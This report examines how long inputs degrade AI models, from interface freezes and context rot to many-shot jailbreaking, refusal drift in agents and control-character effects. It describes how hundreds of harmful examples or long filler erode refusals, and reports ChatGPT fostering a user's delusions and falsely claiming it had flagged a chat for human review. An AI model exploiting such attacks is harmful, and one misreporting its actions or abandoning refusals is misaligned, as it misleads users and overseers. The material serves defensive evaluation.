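OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) rates the fault 8.8 and classes it as exploitable over a network. The tokenizer error has nearly the same score, but here the attacker only has to fill the context window, which on a local server may hold just a few thousand tokens. The NVD also calls the corruption deterministic, meaning the same conditions produce it every time, which makes it easier to exploit reliably.

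The NVD stated in its January 2026 entry that no fix was available. Debian's *CVE-2026-21869*, a page from the Linux project's security tracker, repeats that statement but lists the fault as fixed from package version 7593 onwards. An operator who reads only the description could wrongly conclude that no fix is available.

### Interfaces that freeze

A browser usually runs a web page's code and lays out its text on the same thread, which does one task at a time. The page therefore cannot respond to typing or clicks while it is processing a very long text, and after a few seconds the browser may offer to close it. Pasting a large text can be enough to cause this, because the browser has to break the text into lines and the page may also check its spelling or count its tokens.

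Long answers can cause the same problem more gradually. Answers arrive a token at a time, and a simple interface may format the entire answer again whenever a new token arrives. For an answer of n tokens, the page then formats a total of

n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

Suppose a page reformats the whole answer each time a token arrives, and formatting takes a millionth of a second per token. If the server sends 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds, the page can keep up for the first 20,000 tokens, then falls further and further behind. The server takes about 43 minutes to write an answer of 128,000 tokens, but the page needs more than two and a quarter hours to format it.

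The user may think the assistant has crashed, although the server has finished the answer and is working normally for everyone else. Opening the service in another tab or on another device is a quick way to check whether the server is working. Reloading the page often helps, but it can discard an unsent message. If the interface loads the whole saved conversation at once, the page may freeze again each time the user opens it, even though the text is safe on the server.

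Developers can avoid most of this work by formatting only the new part of an answer and drawing only the text that is on the screen. An interface can also update a few times per second instead of after every token. In the example, five updates per second would cut the formatting work to a tenth, and the page would keep up for the whole answer. ChatGPT's conversion of long pastes into attachments should also help, because it keeps the text out of the message box.

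## How accuracy and instruction-following change as the input grows

Even when a long input passes through the interface, tokenizer and server intact, the model can give a worse answer than it would to a short one. A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still performs a given task to a stated standard, and this can be much shorter than its context window.

A model has no single effective length, because it depends on the task and the accuracy required. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two sets of questions about documents. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the first set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the second. For an operator who requires 85% on the first set, the effective length is at least 128,000 tokens. For one who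 requires 70% on the second set, it is about 8,000 tokens, or about 64,000 if 65% is enough.

Anthropic calls this decline "context rot", a term Willison traced to a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. The term describes a symptom, and researchers disagree about its cause.

### Where the information is in the prompt

The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* made the problem widely known. In its experiments, models received a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the position of that document varied. Models did best when the document with the answer came first or last, and GPT-3.5's score dropped by more than 20 points when it was in the middle.

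That figure comes from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Li, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models. They used 20 documents, put the one with the answer in five different positions, and asked 500 questions in each language. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
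| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did best with the answer at the beginning or end, but for the larger ones the effect is now small. GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten questions out of 500, and some gap between the best and worst of five scores would appear by chance. But the test was fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were random picks from the same collection, while a search tool would return passages that resemble the answer much more closely.

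Researchers usually attribute this pattern to attention. According to the literature review in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), tokens at both ends of a prompt receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a mathematical argument that the bias exists before training starts. Early tokens can influence the answer through all the tokens that follow them, and the last tokens can influence it directly, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage. The paper calls the effect a structural inevitability but leaves measurements in large trained models to future work. GPT-5.2's small gaps suggest that training can overcome most of the bias, so the claim that it is inevitable remains conjecture for current models.

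### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same simple tasks with increasingly long inputs. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

In most of the tests, Chroma hid one sentence (the "needle") in a collection of essays or research papers (the "haystack") and asked the models a question about that sentence. It tested eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Performance declined as the haystack grew, and declined faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. The models did well on short inputs even when the similarity was low, so the questions themselves were not too hard. The needle's position made no notable difference.

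Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and one distractor was about the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were more likely to say that they could not find the answer.

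A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's earlier chats. The full chat history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the relevant parts alone averaged about 300. All the models did markedly better when given only the relevant parts, and a gap remained even for models that reasoned before answering. With the full history, the models also had to find the relevant parts first.

Chroma concludes from the needle tests that input size is the main cause of the decline, but the content changed along with the size. Chroma had written its needles to match a common theme of each haystack, so a longer collection of essays would usually contain more sentences about writing. None of these sentences answered the question, but many may have resembled the answer and made it harder to find. One of Chroma's comparisons supports this reading, because models searching the essays found needles about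 research papers more easily than needles about writing. In the collection of research papers, though, the needle's topic made little difference.

Chroma has no explanation for another of its results. All 18 models did better when it shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order.

### Competition for attention

The attention formula shows why similar text could do more damage than unrelated text. Attention gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the answer has score s, its share is

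eˢ ÷ (eˢ + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

Suppose the answer is a single token with a score of 12 and every neutral token scores 0. Since e¹² is about 163,000 and e⁰ is 1, the answer's share changes like this:

| Other text in the prompt | Share of attention on the answer |
| --- | ---: |
| 32,000 neutral tokens | 84% |
| One rival that also scores 12 | 50% |
| 1 million neutral tokens | 14% |

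Under the formula, one competing token with an equal score takes as much attention as 163,000 neutral tokens. Neutral text can still do harm, because the small amounts of attention that a million neutral tokens take add up.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this idea on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form with other codes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed at 96–100% with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but fell to 11–21% with sentences of the same form.

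Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. At 2,048 tokens, one such sentence typically cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about four, and six or more cut it by a factor of about 30. When no sentence contradicted the correct one, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though the prompt was full of codes for other things. Only prompts of up to 2,048 tokens were ever free of such contradictions.

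This makes the experiment better evidence about contradictions than about merely similar passages. Nothing in the prompt indicated which of the river's codes was correct, so with one rival code even a perfect reader could only guess. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes. The models did worse than an even guess between two codes, but much of the collapse in accuracy comes from the prompt giving no way to identify the right one. Chroma's distractors are a fairer test because a careful reader can distinguish them from the correct passage by details such as whether the text mentions a classmate or a professor.

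Liu also measured how much attention the models placed on the correct sentence. This explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because prompts in this analysis ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much variation length could explain. Liu did not alter the attention to test whether the answers changed, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

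### Adding text without changing the task

A model can find the relevant text in a long prompt and still fail to use it. Du and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by splitting each test problem into the facts and the question and putting filler between them. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, the open model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 points.

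The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. They then masked the filler, so that the model attended only to the facts and the question, as in a short prompt, but these were still thousands of positions apart. Accuracy still fell, and Du and colleagues concluded that length alone reduces it. Liu repeated some of these tests and added a comparison with visible neutral text.

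| Experiment and model | Added text | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Du and colleagues, multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 masked tokens | −21.1 points |
| Du and colleagues, multiple choice, GPT-4o | 30,000 tokens of spaces | −1.0 |
| Liu, multiple choice, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neutral text, 4,096 tokens | −1.6 |
| Liu, multiple choice, Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same amount, masked | −5.2 |
| Liu, multiple choice, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Spaces, 4,096 tokens | −23.1 |
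| Liu, finding a code, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Neutral text, 32,000 tokens | About 0 |
| Liu, finding a code, Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same text, masked | −46 |

Hiding the filler made results worse than leaving it visible, which suggests that length is not the whole cause. Liu attributes this to the long run of empty positions that masking creates, which a model never encounters in training. If so, the masked tests would measure the effect of unusual input rather than length. Thousands of spaces in a row are also unusual, and they worsened results more than ordinary text of the same length.

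Liu's objection is convincing for finding a fact, but less so for reasoning about one. Liu did not test visible neutral text on the multiple-choice questions beyond 4,096 tokens and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. The essays that lowered Llama's score by 24 points were ordinary visible prose.

Models may have trouble with long distances between tokens because they were trained mostly on shorter texts. Du and colleagues link their results to earlier work that attributes such trouble to an uneven distribution of positions in training. Long distances are rare because a text of n tokens has only n − d pairs of tokens that are d positions apart. Even if every training text fills the full training length, only about 1% of pairs are more than 90% of that length apart, and texts shorter than 90% of that length contain no such pairs. Neither Du and colleagues nor Liu retrained a model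 on longer texts to see whether the losses shrank, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of distance between the facts and the question by putting the two next to each other at the end of the prompt, after all the spaces. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, another small open model, so distance cannot be the only cause.

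Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of spaces in the input, GPT-4o made no errors when adding three numbers from a list and lost 7 points on school maths problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the same problems. The published Claude figures are identical for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

Added text may also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred distracting tokens could cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions cut it by 50%. In a separate test on competition maths problems, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, so a tester who uses only easy questions could miss the effect.

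### Proust in a coding prompt

*Qwen vs. Proust* (robertkarl, 2026) describes an informal test from May 2026, in which a programmer gave coding tasks to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model compressed to run on modest hardware. One task was to create a file containing the words "hello world". Another was to extend a small web app that checks whether numbers are prime so that it could also factor them. The programmer inserted Marcel Proust's novel *Swann's Way* partway through the instruction, and the model still did what it was asked.

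The programmer then replaced some of the novel's words with computing terms to make it more confusable, such as "latency" for "time" and "module" for "mind". The model handled this version too.

These results fit the view that unrelated text does little harm, since neither the novel nor the computing terms formed a competing request. The test was also easy because the tasks were simple and the instruction was at the very beginning and end of the prompt, where models tend to do best. Some local servers cut long prompts without returning an error, so the model may not have received most of the novel. A token count from the server would make the evidence stronger by showing how much text the model processed.

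In these experiments, how much performance drops depends heavily on what the added text contains. When the task is to find a fact or carry out a simple request, tens of thousands of neutral tokens can have almost no effect, while a few confusable sentences lower performance a lot. For harder reasoning, nobody has cleanly separated the effect of length from the effect of content.

### Longer inputs that bring more work

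Outside experiments, a longer input usually means a harder task. A 200-page contract has more clauses to compare than a 20-page one. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder, the reverse of the usual design. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The leading closed models did quite well on several basic tasks, but performance collapsed as difficulty rose. A good score at 128,000 tokens therefore applies only to tasks of similar difficulty.

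*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that models also succeeded less often when given more items to process in one prompt. Padding each item with noise made little further difference.

An agent's success seems to depend more on how many steps rely on each other than on the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared tasks of 2 to 32 steps with three kinds of context: an ordinary one, one padded with extra text, and one that the software kept short. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the ordinary context, 0.67 with the padded one and 0.50 with the shortened one. Padding lowered success overall but did not make it decline faster as tasks grew longer. Shortening the context did make it decline faster, probably because it removed information that later steps needed. An operator who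 trims an agent's history to save money may therefore make long tasks fail more often.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) provides similar evidence for coding agents. Tasks that required more dependent repairs were harder even when the agents' prompts were similar in length.

### Instructions that are still in the prompt

A model can also ignore an instruction that is still in its input. *LOCA-bench* (2026) reports that agents missed explicit requirements more often as their context grew. In one example, the user told the agent to record results in an existing file without changing its column names. The agent did not open the file to check, and wrote the results under different names.

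Long system prompts often contain many rules, and the number of rules is a problem in itself. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit or a banned word, and checked each rule with a program. The share of rules they followed fell as the list grew. *@skills* (2026) cites a study in which the best model followed 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions, which means it missed about 160 of them. Even a very reliable model will rarely satisfy a long list in full. If it follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 80 rules in only

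0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 20% of answers

An instruction's position also affects whether models follow it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) put identical instructions in different parts of the prompt. Models complied 26% of the time when the instruction was in a tool description and 65% when the prompt repeated it. But the instruction's content explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did, so moving a rule that models tend to ignore may not be enough to make them follow it.

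An instruction at the top of a prompt also gets further away as the model writes. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models in an earlier benchmark began to depart noticeably from instructions after about 4,000 tokens of output, and the departures grew as the output approached 16,000 tokens. Distance may be one reason, but a longer answer also offers more chances to break a rule. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each paragraph, it will break it at least once in about 63% of 100-paragraph answers, even if distance has no effect. An experimenter could separate the effects of distance and answer length by measuring the error rate per paragraph while varying the amount of text before the answer begins. In Chen's tests of compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke its rule while the full history was still in the prompt, so distance doesn't always cause errors.

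*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes remembering a rule from continuing to apply it. An assistant may recite a rule correctly and still break it, so asking it to repeat its instructions isn't enough to check that it still follows them.

### Adding more text to a working prompt

Operators often respond to a failure by adding another rule to the prompt. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, analysed what happened when people did this in a contest. The 247 participants wrote prompts to attack or defend a model and played 29,084 matches. The analysis covers more than 1,000 cases in which someone lengthened a prompt.

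The median change in score was zero, but between 11% and 17% of additions led to a severe collapse, and the worst lost more than half of the potential score. The risk did not rise steadily with length. For attack prompts, moderate additions did less damage than very large ones. For defence prompts, those that started at medium length had the worst outcomes.

The figures don't show that length caused the collapses. The participants chose what to add, so each change altered the prompt's content as well as its length, and a new rule can contradict an old one. Opponents were also looking for weaknesses, which makes a collapse more likely than in ordinary use. The results are still a good reason for an operator to retest a prompt after every addition, even one that seems harmless.

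### Requests spread over several turns

Users often explain what they want a little at a time, which lowers a model's performance even in short conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete requests for tasks such as programming, database queries and maths into pieces. In one maths problem about a boy making snowballs, the first message asks only how long he needs to get ready, and later ones add how fast he works, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

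The experiment covered 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models averaged 90% when they received the whole request at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, which are far too short to strain a context window.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it after the user supplied information that contradicted it. A wrong early answer stays in the conversation history, where it can act much like a distractor.

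*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that the models are inherently unreliable and attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. It reports that a method aimed at this mismatch recovers much of the lost performance. If this explanation is right, a model with a larger context window would make the same mistakes, because the user has not yet put the missing information in the prompt.

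## How long inputs affect refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, refer people in crisis to support, and avoid encouraging dangerous beliefs. A long input can change this behaviour even when every instruction is still in the prompt. In some experiments the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests a model declines) falls as the prompt grows, while in others it rises, or rises and then falls. The effect depends largely on whether the added text contains examples of harmful behaviour or is only filler.

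### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains several English sentences with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English sentence, the model will usually translate it. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces its first demonstration to GPT-3 and notes that researchers are still investigating the mechanism.

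Safety training changes a model's weights so that a refusal is the most likely reply to a harmful request. But the reply also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt contains hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to comply too, and enough of these examples can override its safety training.

Anthropic named this many-shot jailbreaking. A "shot" is one example, and jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

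### Anthropic's 2024 experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all of which newer models have replaced. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0, using prompts of up to 256 examples, or nearly 70,000 tokens. Some tests asked for help with misuse, such as disinformation. Others used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult.

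Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 in these tests, while 256 worked consistently. In the misuse tests, the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, suggests this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning.

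The number of tokens cannot fully explain the effect. Llama 2 showed the same trend on the personality questions, although its context window was only 4,096 tokens. With Claude 2.0, prompts with similar numbers of examples could succeed or fail depending on the examples' topics.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer, which let them detect changes long before such answers became common. If P is the probability of that answer and n is the number of examples, their results fit this formula:

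average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and falls to zero when it is certain. C sets the starting point, and safety training that makes the answer less likely raises C. The exponent α determines how quickly the examples take effect. K is the lower limit of the left side, so if K is above zero, the harmful answer never becomes certain, however many examples the prompt contains.

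The table uses invented values to show what happens if extra safety training doubles C from 8 to 16 but leaves α at 0.5 and K at 0.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the harmful answer, C = 8 | Probability after extra training, C = 16 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

The extra training makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely when the prompt contains one example, but with 1,024 examples it lowers the probability only from 78% to 61%. Each probability in the middle column appears one row lower in the right column, so an attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result after the extra training. An assessor who tested only short prompts would greatly overestimate the benefit.

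Longer context windows also reduce the benefit of this kind of training. A window of 1 million tokens can hold about 14 times as many examples as the longest prompts in the study. If α is 0.5, that would cancel out a roughly 3.8-fold increase in C.

### What the mitigations changed

As the table shows, ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts, and again C rose while α stayed about the same. However, the training prompts contained at most ten examples, and the tests of the supervised version went up to 30, so the experiment leaves open whether training on hundreds of examples would work better. Anil and colleagues also accept that a different kind of training might succeed.

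A lasting fix would have to lower α or raise K. In the formula, a K of 3 would keep the probability below 5% at any length. But lowering α could also damage useful in-context learning, which followed the same kind of power law on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. If the same mechanism produces both, a model that can no longer learn harmful behaviour from examples might also get worse at learning a translation style or a report format.

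Changing the prompt before it reached the model gave mixed results. In a test with 205 examples, adding demonstrations of refusals at the start lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. Adding written warnings at both the start and the end lowered it to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less helpful on ordinary requests.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* later reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to limits in how models process long contexts and calls for protections beyond input checks.

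*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt. It reports that attacks succeeded substantially less often on both open and hosted models, while the models kept most of their usefulness. In another experiment, several examples at the start of Claude 2.0's prompt barely helped. Position may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and examples.

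### Long prompts full of harmless text

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that long, harmless text could also make several models, including some from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini families, more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of long inputs on agents. The researchers used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, with simulated tools that prevent real damage. Each task has a harmless counterpart. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would be more likely to come from the added text than from the task itself. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, or less for models with lower input limits.

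The table gives their results with random tokens as filler.

| Agent's model | Refusals of harmful tasks as filler increased | Performance on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
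| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10%, while its results section gives half the original 80%. Either would be a large fall. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose erratically. It was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although the agent's performance had continued to decline.

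The small changes deserve less weight. The easiest version of AgentHarm has only 44 tasks, so a 10-point change is about four tasks. The refusal rates also depend on the models that judged the answers. GPT-4.1-nano judged three of the four agents, including the one that ran on GPT-4.1-nano. It missed many of GPT-5's refusals because GPT-5 often declined by offering a harmless alternative. For GPT-5, the researchers therefore switched the judge to GPT-4o and revised its instructions. They also reached some models through an intermediary service, whose filters could have affected the results.

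The researchers also tested fiction, encyclopedia articles and descriptions of other tasks as filler. GPT-4.1-nano completed the harmful tasks least well when the filler described other tasks, which fits the evidence that competing text lowers performance more than unrelated text. Some of those other tasks were also harmful, so this test does not isolate the effect of harmless filler.

### Useful harmful answers or confused ones

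A lower refusal rate makes a model more dangerous only if it can still carry out the request. The share of harmful requests that succeed is

(1 − refusal rate) × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and succeeds at 75% of those it attempts. It then completes 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of all harmful requests. If a long prompt halves the refusal rate to 40% but impairs the model so much that only 10% of its attempts succeed, it completes 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. Someone looking only at the refusal rate would conclude that the model had become more dangerous, even though it completes fewer harmful requests.

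Grok 4 Fast seems to be one such case. It refused less often with long filler, but its performance on harmful tasks also dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. It did no better on harmless tasks, so caution does not explain the drop. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying because, up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and completed harmful tasks slightly better.

A model confused by a long input can also appear cautious. GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks as the filler grew, but it also got worse at harmless ones. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. For example, an agent that has lost track of its task might reply that it cannot help, and a judge could count that as a refusal.

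A more detailed grading scheme can separate irrelevant answers from safe ones. *LongSafety* (2024) sorts answers to harmful questions into four groups: irrelevant, harmful, harmful with some warning, and relevant but harmless, which includes refusals. An irrelevant answer counts as a failure to follow the instruction, not as a safe response.

Confusion is less likely to explain the many-shot results, because the examples show the model what kind of answer to give. But Anil and colleagues measured whether the model complied, using the probability of chosen answers and a program that detects refusals. An insult or a "yes" to a personality question shows that the model has adopted the behaviour, but not that it could give accurate help with a dangerous task.

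For agents, the timing of a refusal matters too. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool, and that long filler increased this share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent might search for private information and refuse only when the next step is to publish it. A test that records only the final refusal would count this as safe.

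As models get better at working with long inputs, they will less often be too confused to give a harmful answer. An operator who replaces a model that fails at 100,000 tokens with one that doesn't should therefore test refusals again at that length.

### Refusals in newer models

A model can correctly refuse an unsafe task at first and then do it later. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) studies long sessions with tool-using agents and measures how often the agent later did the unsafe task in sessions that began with a refusal.

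| Model | Initial refusals that later gave way |
| --- | ---: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Llama 3.3 70B | 10% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | More than 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of sessions and later gave way in about 6% of all sessions. GPT-4o initially refused in 57% and later gave way in at least 14% of all sessions. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the more recent Mistral Large 3, so newer models are not always more stable. The sessions also put continued pressure on the agent, so the figures combine the effects of pressure and length.

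Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In conversations of several turns, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns, although some answers were longer and more detailed than desirable. The company's June card for Sonnet 5 reports that it tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

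Multi-turn conversations can be short, so good results on them do not show how a model behaves after 200,000 tokens. The September card also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over several turns. An application that cuts its system prompt to make room for a long input would lose that benefit, even if the input did not affect the model's trained behaviour.

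### A conversation of over one million words

In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks encouraging a user, Allan Brooks, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). The transcripts contain over a million words, and Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them.

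When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had submitted critical flags and marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, the team sent a general message about chatbot errors.

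The transcripts show that ChatGPT's safeguards failed badly, but not that length caused the failure. As the conversation got longer, Brooks's belief in the discoveries grew and ChatGPT's replies endorsing them accumulated. Those replies could have acted like the examples in a many-shot prompt, in which case their content mattered as well as their number. ChatGPT's false claims about reporting are even weaker evidence that length was the cause, because a model can misdescribe its abilities in its first reply.

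Missing text could also have contributed. At Google's word-to-token rate, a million words are about 1.25 to 1.67 million tokens, which is more than the context windows of the leading models even in late 2026. The whole exchange therefore could not have fit in the model's prompt by the end, and the model may have lost early messages that would have corrected it.

The case also became known because it went wrong, so a researcher would need to compare it with equally long conversations that stayed safe and short ones that failed in the same way. To isolate length, the researcher would need to send the same message to the same version of a model after short and long histories, with and without the delusional content, and repeat each combination many times.

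### OpenAI's account of long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The model's weights do not change during a chat, so "degrade" here describes its behaviour.

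OpenAI can observe far more conversations than any outside researcher, so its statement is better evidence of a general pattern than a single transcript. But the statement doesn't include a failure rate or the length at which the problem begins.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. The company estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The post doesn't specify how long the conversations were, or whether the figure applies to each reply or to a whole conversation. If it applies to each reply, a conversation with hundreds of replies could still contain several failures.

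A long history can also help a model respond safely, because an ordinary question may mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for such cases. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe responses remain.

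The same update added safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Like a pinned instruction, they keep information in the prompt that would otherwise be missing. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT too cautious with a user, or not cautious enough.

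## What repeated or meaningless text does to a model

A long run of one repeated token can affect a model very differently from a novel of the same length in tokens. Much of a model's training text resembles a novel's varied wording, but runs of thousands of identical tokens are rare in it. Such a run can make a model ignore instructions, answer a question nobody asked or write out text it memorised in training. Unlike tokenizer crashes, these failures happen inside the model, and they can occur even when the prompt fits easily in the context window.

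### Dropbox's experiments with control characters

In 2023 the file-storage company Dropbox was testing OpenAI's models for features that answer questions about documents. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes the effects of adding control characters, which make a device perform an action, such as moving the cursor, rather than represent a letter.

In one test, GPT-3.5, which then had a window of 4,096 tokens, received two unrelated questions separated by carriage returns. It answered both questions when there was one carriage return between them, but only the second when there were 350. Even at one token each, 350 carriage returns fill less than 9% of the window, so the first question was still in the prompt.

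The length of the repeated text doesn't explain the result either. About 4,000 backspace characters, which nearly filled the context window, had no effect, but 450 copies of a code for backspace written in two ordinary characters were enough to make the model ignore the first question.

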